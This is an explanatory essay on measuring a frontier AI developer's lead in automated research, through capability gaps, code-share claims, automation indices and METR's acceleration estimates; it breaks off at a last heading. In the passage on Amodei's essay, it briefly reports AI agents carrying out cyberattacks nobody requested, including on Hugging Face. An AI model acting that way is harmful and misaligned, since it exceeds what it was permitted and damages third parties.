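# How large is a leading AI developer's lead in automated research, and how could it be verified?

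## What is a lead in automated AI research?

Automated AI research is research and engineering on AI systems done by AI systems, with or without human direction. The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models now use them to help build the next ones, and some companies may benefit from this more than others. People call this advantage a lead, but they use the word for at least four different quantities, and a company can be ahead on one while level or behind on another.

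### The work and who does it

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers slightly at each step to improve the model's outputs. Because a full run is so expensive, most research happens beforehand and on a smaller scale. For example, a researcher who thinks a model would learn faster if its data came in a different order writes the code to try it, trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. Most ideas fail at this stage. The rest go through larger tests, and a few are used in the next full run. Much of the daily work is tedious. According to Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, it consists of adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, comparing outputs and finding ways to get more performance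 out of the same hardware.

An AI agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. It writes code, runs it, reads the result and continues from there. A researcher can give an agent one step of the work, such as writing the code for an experiment she has described, or several steps, from a rough idea to a finished comparison. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides the skills needed for full automation into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth trying. Its analysts find the evidence of fast improvement clearer for engineering. Their evidence for taste includes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested the hypotheses themselves. The models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven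 days. The comparison is weak because it covers only two people and one problem, but it is an example of researchers leaving the ideas as well as the code to models.

The most extreme form of automated AI research is a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement, and the company wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet reached that point. *When AI Builds AI* counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation. It reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By CSET's definition, every large developer has automated its research to some extent, so the question is how much.

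Automated AI research depends on *compute*, the processing power available to train models, run experiments and run AI agents. In practice, compute means specialised chips in data centres and the electricity to power them. A developer can use the same chips for any of these purposes or to answer customers' questions, so if it uses more of them to run research agents, it has fewer left for the experiments those agents propose.

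### Four quantities under one name

The *capability gap* is the difference in points between two developers' best models on a common scale. One public scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a score. Epoch AI's *Overview* listed 41 of them in June 2026. The index uses many benchmarks because no single one can compare models over several years. Developers report results on different tests, and the best models soon score close to 100% on the older ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which draws on educational testing. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistician can estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together.

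Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. When a model of capability $C$ takes a benchmark of difficulty $D$, its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where the slope $\alpha$ expresses how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fixed the units by placing two well-known models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5, at 130 and 150. What ten points amount to varies from test to test. Between 140 and 150 the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on a benchmark with a shallow slope, WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on a steeper one, ARC-AGI, although Epoch AI rates the two as equally difficult.

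The index has several limits as a measure of a lead. Each value comes with a 90% range, so a small gap may be noise. Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, in which case the index overestimates its capability. The index also measures general capability, so a model that was unusually good at AI research but mediocre elsewhere would get a low score. Epoch AI treats its scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be as impressive at 140 as at 100, but it warns that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, that benchmark scores may be useful for little more than ranking models. The model with the higher score is probably better, but the scores don't establish by how much.

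The *time gap* largely avoids this objection. It is the number of months since the leader first had what its rival has now. Measuring it requires only a ranking of the models and the date when the leader first matched the rival's present score, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it as long as the models stay in the same order. However, CSET reports that developers often use new models internally before releasing them, whereas outsiders mostly see release dates. If the leader holds its models back for longer than the rival does, a time gap calculated from release dates will be too small.

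Both of these gaps describe existing models, whereas the *capacity ratio* describes the work that goes into the next ones. It is the leader's research capacity divided by a rival's. A developer's research capacity is the amount of useful AI research that its AI systems can do in a month, roughly the number of agents it can run multiplied by the useful work each one does. The ratio therefore depends on compute as well as model quality. It is the hardest of the four to pin down, because "useful AI research" has no agreed unit and because the multiplication assumes that several weak agents can replace a strong one, which is false for problems that the weak agents cannot solve at all.

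The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster a developer's models improve with AI help than they would without it. A developer with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in a year as it would in eighteen months without AI. The multiplier describes a single developer, so measuring a lead requires comparing two developers' multipliers. Nobody observes how fast the same company would have progressed on the same research without AI, so people who have seen the same data can still disagree. Experts at CSET's workshop, for example, reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau as automation increases.

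### An invented example

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both have models that score 160 on the index. Alder has enough compute to run 3,000 research agents, and Birch has enough for 1,000. The capability gap and the time gap are both zero, but the capacity ratio is three.

Suppose further that either company would gain one index point a month without AI help, that Birch's agents raise this to 1.2 points, and that Alder's raise it to 1.5. Having three times as many agents does not make Alder three times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training-data company Mechanize, made a similar point about real developers to Transformer, saying that automating the research effort is useful but would not by itself drive enormous progress. After a year, Alder is at 178 and Birch at 174.4, a capability gap of 3.6 points. Alder passed 174.4 about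 2.4 months before the end of the year, so the time gap is 2.4 months. Someone who compared only the models on the first day would have correctly found them equal, but would have missed Alder's faster rate of progress.

In the reverse case, Alder leads on capability, with a model that scores 166 against Birch's 160, but it has only enough compute to run 250 agents against Birch's 3,000. If each Alder agent does four times as much useful work as a Birch agent, Alder's research capacity equals that of 1,000 Birch agents, and the capacity ratio is one third. As before, the company with less capacity, now Alder, improves by 1.2 points a month, and the company with more improves by 1.5. How many months ahead is Alder?

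Alder passed 160, Birch's current level, five months ago, so the time gap is five months. But Birch gains on Alder by only 0.3 points a month, and at that rate would need twenty months to draw level. If Alder stopped all work on better models, Birch would close the six-point gap in four months. Each figure correctly answers a different question about Alder's lead, and they are easy to confuse. In reality, the speeds would also change. A better model raises its owner's research capacity, which may bring the next model sooner, and the strength of that feedback is one of the main points in dispute.

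### Why anyone wants the number

The demand for pacing comes largely from inside the companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement those workers published on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to brake if needed, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* put it, and did not ask for a pause. Their central point was that every company and every country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever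 the others do, though all would do better if all held back. A developer that knows it is well ahead is a partial exception, since it can slow down alone for a while without falling behind. IFP's analysts note that the statement offers no specific justification for its claims. They find empirical support for the claim that full automation is close, but mostly qualitative arguments for the danger and for pacing as the remedy.

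In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. One was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build AI. (IFP points out that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up.) The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, without halting training. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company with access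 like an employee's, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He also maintains that a coordinated strategy would not reduce the developers' commercial advantage or the United States' lead, which is hard to judge without knowing how large those leads are.

A developer can also choose to use up part of its lead. If it is six months ahead, it could give some of that time to safety work and still release its next model no later than its rival. Anthropic's own policy on pausing depends on whether it has a significant lead. IFP proposes moving staff and compute from the riskiest automated research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial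 lead" for the sake of its mission. The company also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), who wants the race stopped outright, called the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. How generous the promise is depends on how long Anthropic's lead is. Fourteen days is about half of a one-month lead and a twenty-sixth of a one-year lead, though Anthropic would lose less of its lead than these fractions suggest, because its older models keep working in the meantime.

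Anyone who plans to act on a lead needs to know how large it is, on which of the four measures, and how long it would last during a pause. The time gap alone is not enough to work out how long the lead would last, which depends on the rivals' speed and on exactly what work stops. Someone other than the leader also has to be able to check both answers. That is difficult at present because, as CSET found, almost everything outsiders know about automated research comes from what the companies choose to publish.

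## How much of a developer's research does AI do?

On this question, the companies mostly publish percentages or ratios, such as the share of code that AI writes or the number of agents working per researcher. Each company defines its own figure and calculates it from its own records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that developers, governments and outsiders could track instead. Some concern oversight, such as how often human reviewers miss flawed AI work. Others relate to how much of the research AI does, and a few of those would let an outsider compare two developers.

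### Code written by AI

The best-known figure is the share of new code that AI writes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put Google's share at 50% when it presented its results for the last quarter of 2025, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic says its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, and more than 90% of code contributions in September. The September figure comes from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, which Business Standard covered in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

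Press reports make even this short series hard to interpret. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* covered the same Anthropic document. A reader could see either ten points of progress by September or none, depending on which headline they relied on.

It is also unclear what unit these percentages measure. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also didn't disclose how much of the generated code is used without human edits. Suppose an engineer has Claude write 90 lines of routine tests, then writes ten lines herself that change how a model learns. Claude wrote 90% of the lines, but only half of the contributions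 if each set of changes counts as one, and the engineer wrote the part that was research. Google's 50% covers all new code at the company, most of which presumably has nothing to do with training AI models.

Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Infobae traces the 90% figure to the same internal records. Anthropic also sells the coding agent Claude Code, and the figure serves as advertising for it.

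### More code is not the same as more research

The multiples are more striking than the shares. In June Anthropic wrote that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By the filing's count, daily code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the average for 2024. (The baselines differ, so dividing 45 by eight does not give the growth over the summer.)

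If research had sped up by anything like that factor, the result would be hard to miss. Yet METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving only about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. One reason for the difference is that somebody has to check the code. The Next Web reports that human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, and that the company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes that part 45 times faster. The project now needs

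$$0.6 + \frac{0.4}{45} \approx 0.61$$

of its former time, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. Instant coding would only raise this to about 1.7.

People also ask for more code when it takes less effort to produce. A researcher who once wrote one version of an experiment can have an agent write twenty, which increases the volume of code twentyfold even if nineteen of the versions are useless.

OpenAI's figures have the same weakness. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on September 6, reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew a great deal in that time, which would raise the number of experiments with or without agents. It expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics because tasks that resist automation take up a growing share of researchers'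 effort and become bottlenecks.

### Work that AI leads

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's share of the research more directly with its R&D Automation Index, published on September 17. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates research and development tasks on a scale of automation levels devised by Epoch AI. At AL0, AI has no part in the task. AL1 and AL2 cover small degrees of help. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, no human is involved.

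The researcher from the previous section wants to know whether a model learns faster when its data comes in a different order. At AL3, she would tell the agent what code to write, review the code, tell the agent which runs to start and go through the results with it. At AL4, she would ask it to find out whether the order matters, then check its findings. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the system would spot the problem itself, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put that into use.

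Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so it collaborated on at least 64% without leading (AL3). Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude had reached AL5.

The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic calls a prototype, and its accuracy is uncertain. Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and notes that its own models made the ratings. People write such messages to get work done, and may not mention how much help they had. A model from the same family as the one under assessment may also miss the same flaws, and rate work as finished when a human reviewer would send it back. The percentage also depends on whether the developer weights tasks equally, by the hours they would take a person, or by their importance to the next model.

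The sharp rise is also partly a product of the scale. If agents could already do nearly enough of many tasks in February to count as leading them, a modest improvement would make all of those tasks count at once, while a large improvement within AL3 would leave the 26% unchanged. The figures are at best indirect evidence that AI can help speed up the development of future models, since a task that Claude leads may take as long as before, or may be one that nobody would otherwise have done. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called them the clearest indication yet of such a speedup.

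OpenAI made a different kind of claim, that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the September 2026 deadline about a year earlier. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured its own performance and announced the result. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completes one such task in three and a system that completes nine in ten could both qualify. "Under human direction" could describe either AL3 or AL4.

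OpenAI's published evidence is more informative than the label. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a human would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which might make the agents look better than they are if most of those tasks went badly. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers presumably give agents harder work as they improve, so the success rate could stay flat even if the agents got much better.

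OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents produce by type of work, using six phases that Epoch AI had proposed for AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. All types of work grew between January and August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a very small share. This is consistent with people setting the direction and agents carrying it out, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who makes the decisions. Dropping a project takes one sentence, while the code for it may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it.

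### Researchers' time and opinions

Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, using software that watches their screens and sorts the time by activity. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing AI agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. It would also be harder to fake by generating unneeded code. However, the software would raise privacy concerns and miss things a screen doesn't show, such as an idea that comes on a walk or the greater mental effort of an hour spent checking someone else's work. Researchers' use of time may also shift because the company's priorities change for reasons unrelated to AI.

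OpenAI's closest published figure measures how long its agents work. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. The median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of AI processing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The 3.1 ratio does not mean that agents do three quarters of the research, because an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

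Data from Claude Code users in general provides some evidence of how people and agents divide decisions. Anthropic used a classifier to attribute each decision in a session to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The same split may not hold inside a frontier developer, where the users are more expert and the problems less familiar.

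Companies can also survey their staff, as Anthropic does. The AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reviewers objected to the sample size and to the granularity and framing of the questions, and cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with the company's Mythos Preview model, according to the AI news site gentic.news.

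The fourfold estimate is well above the 1.9-fold speedup in model improvement that METR later found. Both figures could be right, because a researcher can produce four times as many results without the company's models improving four times as fast. But Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect researchers' answers to err in both directions. People may overestimate how much a new tool helps them, and may stop noticing the help once they are used to it. They may also leave out tasks that AI has fully taken over, because they no longer think of those tasks as part of their job.

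### Spending on machines and people

An accountant would look at the budget. If AI does work that people used to do, the share of research spending that goes to compute should rise. The formula in Chan and colleagues is

$$\frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

where the total includes staff, compute and everything else. Companies already keep these accounts, and tax law supplies standard definitions of research and development. The trouble is that training runs are compute as well. A developer that spends $20 million on staff and $80 million on compute has a share of 80%. If it doubles its compute bill by training a bigger model, the share rises to 89%, and AI does no more of the research than before. Changes in the price of chips move the figure too, as does plain waste.

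According to Anthropic's filing, the value of the company's own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses in April 2026. Business Standard reports that this value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. However, the price to customers is not the cost of running the model, the personnel figure excludes pay in shares, and the staff who use Claude include people in sales and operations, whose work isn't AI research.

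Headcount is also hard to interpret, because it may grow even as AI automates more of the work. Infobae reports that Anthropic's workforce grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Chan and colleagues anticipate such growth, arguing that AI makes people more valuable as long as some tasks still need them. A company may therefore want more people right up to the point where it needs hardly any.

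A breakdown of compute by purpose would be more useful than the total, because it would separate the chips that run research agents from those that train models or serve customers. If the agents' share rose faster than the customers' share, that would point to research being automated and not just to the company growing. Anthropic has published one small piece of such a breakdown. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research. So the company can evidently sort its workloads by purpose and by whether AI drives them.

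### Tests on set research tasks

The remaining approach is to give a model a piece of research work and score the result. Some tests cover software engineering. In others, models compete on machine learning problems, work on research engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted, or replicate published papers. In one of its own tests, Anthropic gives Claude code for training an AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. According to a summary on Gaugr's blog, Claude went from making the code about 3 times as fast to about 52 times as fast in under a year.

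This is real progress on a task developers care about, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting code. Wasteful code leaves room for huge gains, but experts have presumably already spent many hours on the code that a frontier developer uses for its main training runs. As with writing code, a 52-fold gain in one step may do little for the project as a whole.

Anthropic has also tested research judgement, where the evidence is weaker so far, by comparing a model's choice of the next step in a research session with the human's choice. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If this result holds up, it matters more than the training-code result, although picking a good next step is still far short of picking a good research programme.

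Chan and colleagues describe the well-known faults of set tasks. Real research has vaguer goals and takes longer, models may have seen the answers in training, and scores vary with the tools and instructions a model gets. A fairer trial would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same tasks, but that means hiring skilled researchers, whose results also vary from one trial to the next. Set tasks are still very useful for measuring a lead, because an outsider can give two developers' models the same task under the same conditions. However, the outsider normally can't test the internal model that a developer keeps for its own researchers.

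### Can any of this rank two developers?

A metric can rank two developers only if both apply it the same way, which rules out several of the fourteen for now. For instance, staff may not follow lists of what AI systems may do without approval, and companies with different infrastructure would write those lists differently. Five other metrics look usable. The last column gives Chan and colleagues' rating of how commercially or politically sensitive each one is.

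| Metric | What it would show about two developers | Main obstacle | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on set research tasks | Whose model does better at the same work | Tasks differ from real research | Low |
| Staff survey | Where researchers believe AI saves more time | Answers are subjective | Low |
| Compute efficiency | Whose research cuts the compute needed for a given score faster | Gains have other causes besides AI | Low to moderate |
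| Compute as a share of research spending | Who relies more on machines relative to staff | Bigger training runs raise it too | Moderate |
| Compute by purpose | How much each devotes to its own research agents | Companies sort their workloads differently | High |

A breakdown of compute by purpose comes closest to measuring research capacity, but it is also what companies have most reason to keep secret. In 2024, many stopped disclosing even the compute they use for initial training.

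The public figures do not fill the gap. Google's 50% and Anthropic's 90% are months apart, cover different kinds of code and may use different units. The agent counts look more promising. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, they did the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day, or about 17 for each of the company's 5,300 employees. OpenAI's figure is 3.1, but this difference alone doesn't establish that Anthropic is more than five times as automated.

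The figures of 17 and 3.1 can't be compared directly, because the first is divided by all employees and the second by the labour of the research organisation alone, which for OpenAI includes managers and people who build infrastructure. Anthropic's count may also include agents that are waiting for an experiment to finish. A company that split every task between two agents would double its count without doing any more research.

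Companies may also have reasons to misreport how much of their research AI does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as putting AI that helps build the next AI at the core of the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company with that plan has reason to show investors a high figure. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might instead understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data with a standard protocol, which would at least mean that companies answer the same survey questions.

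Even honest and comparable percentages could give a false picture of a developer's lead, because the last tasks to be automated may matter most. Two developers might each have automated 95% of their research tasks, and both might be slowed by the same need for humans to decide the research direction. If one then automated those decisions, its percentage would rise by only a few points, but its research might become much faster.

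No published figure ranks one developer above another. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on November 5 that the company would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports, but that will also be one company's account of itself. A common scheme exists in outline. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* offers a list of research tasks, modelled on a standard classification of occupations, partly as a shared vocabulary for developers. OpenAI has used that list to sort its agents' work, and Anthropic has used Epoch AI's automation levels to grade Claude's. If each company used both the list and the levels, and the same outside rater graded a sample of each company's records, their results would be the first that anyone could fairly compare.

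## How much faster does AI make a developer's progress?

Even a reliable figure for the share of research that AI does would leave open how much faster the research goes. Amdahl's law, which came up above in connection with code review at Anthropic, relates the two. If a fraction $p$ of a job becomes $k$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

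$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{k}}$$

Suppose coding takes up 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 3% of the original time, the other work still takes 70%, and the project runs 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4, times as fast. For the project to run twice as fast, AI would have to make about 56% of the work ten times faster.

The overall speed-up can also be small when AI takes part in a large share of the work but helps only modestly. If AI takes part in 90% of the work but makes it only 1.5 times as fast, because people still read and correct everything, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.6), again about 1.4. According to Anthropic's index, Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the company's research and development. If that is a share of working time, it is consistent with anything from no speed-up to a tenfold one.

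The formula is hard to apply because $p$ is a share of the time the work took before AI. Someone who timed the first project today would find that coding takes only 4% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that AI could hardly have helped. The formula also assumes that researchers do the same steps in the same proportions, but they do more of the work that AI has made faster. And finishing a research project sooner does not by itself produce a better model sooner, since models also improve through bigger training runs.

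The alternative is to compare how fast the models improve now with how fast they improved before, without looking at the tasks. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, reports on an investigation that ran from August 12 to October 29. METR calls its access unprecedented. Anthropic showed it metrics on pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) and reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success). METR also saw the training compute used in each domain, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

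Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team interviewed roughly 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. For the unreleased models, METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

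The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on it before and after October 2025, and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the later rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it previously made in two.

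METR based its overall conclusion on judgement rather than a formula. Most of the staff who worked on the project believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within the team, and the evidence that divided them may not be public.

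The confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate covers noise in the scores but not the choice of method. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Adding models can change every score on the index because the method estimates them all together.

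METR gives reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to train a model on. A model could improve quickly on these tasks and much more slowly at, say, choosing a research direction. Anthropic's growth rate from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make any later growth look like a larger acceleration. On the other hand, METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that gains on the index have at times understated gains in real-world impact.

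### Why the unreleased models matter

Anyone with access only to Anthropic's released models would have found less acceleration. The company's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document on capabilities and risks published with the model, put the figure at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its number was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

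Three of these appear in the public version as Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Including these extra models changes the shape of the curve as well as its slope. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the company's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump into METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. By this conversion, the horizon rose from about 12 hours to 87 in two months.

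But one jump is poor evidence of a faster trend. A company that trains a much larger model than before will get a jump whether or not AI did any of the research, and may then continue at its old pace from a higher starting point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that this was a defensible reading of Anthropic's record based on public models alone, though he never believed it. He thinks the unreleased models rule it out because they continue the steeper climb after Mythos. They do strengthen the evidence, but it rests on three models trained within a few months of each other, and no outsider has reproduced their scores.

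### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A developer also makes faster progress if it buys more chips, hires more researchers or finds better data. But one of these can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. If Anthropic had tripled its training compute every year both before and after October 2025, compute would have contributed equally to both periods and could not explain why progress sped up.

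METR applied this test to training compute and is confident that faster compute growth does not explain the acceleration. This is its best-supported statement about causes, because it had the compute figures for each domain of training. It is much less certain about AI's share, which it tentatively puts at about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing entirely on its own.

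Knowing the size of the acceleration doesn't help identify its cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, across all developers, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, also a factor of 1.9. AI agents did little research then. The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the growing use of reinforcement learning to train them. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can therefore double the pace by itself, and a chart of benchmark scores would look much the same if automated research had doubled it instead.

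So the argument that AI is the cause has to rest on what METR saw inside Anthropic, and most of that is secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

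Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who replied for the company, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show others how to go faster, adding to the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, but a company that cared only about protecting its lead would make the same redactions.

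An objection that needs none of the secret evidence came from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training. Developers also use compute to run experiments, and if AI lets researchers produce more ideas worth testing, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

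$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles the labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast. With the extra labour alone, progress would be $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, times as fast, so AI by itself delivers a little under half of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that counting research compute cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80% to less than 50%, and says this conclusion does not depend on the particular equation.

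This is partly a dispute about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute only because AI had made it worth having, one could fairly credit AI with the whole gain. How much the research compute grew is a factual question that Anthropic could answer from its accounts. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for comparing developers, because a rival with an equally good model but no spare chips would get only the smaller gain.

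Staff numbers raise the same difficulty, because Anthropic's total headcount does not show whether the number of researchers grew faster than in earlier years. METR had staffing data, whereas Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the human workforce kept growing at about its old rate. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She says the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of today's faster pace to AI.

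METR's figures compare Anthropic with its own past, but they can be converted into a rough progress multiplier. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from the old rate to 1.9 times that rate, Anthropic without AI would be running at about 1.18 times its old rate, and the multiplier is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. If AI accounts for under half of the increase, as Tadepalli estimates, the multiplier is at most about 1.3. Both results assume AI did not contribute to the old rate, which is not quite true, since Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude in 2025.

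### Twice as fast as what?

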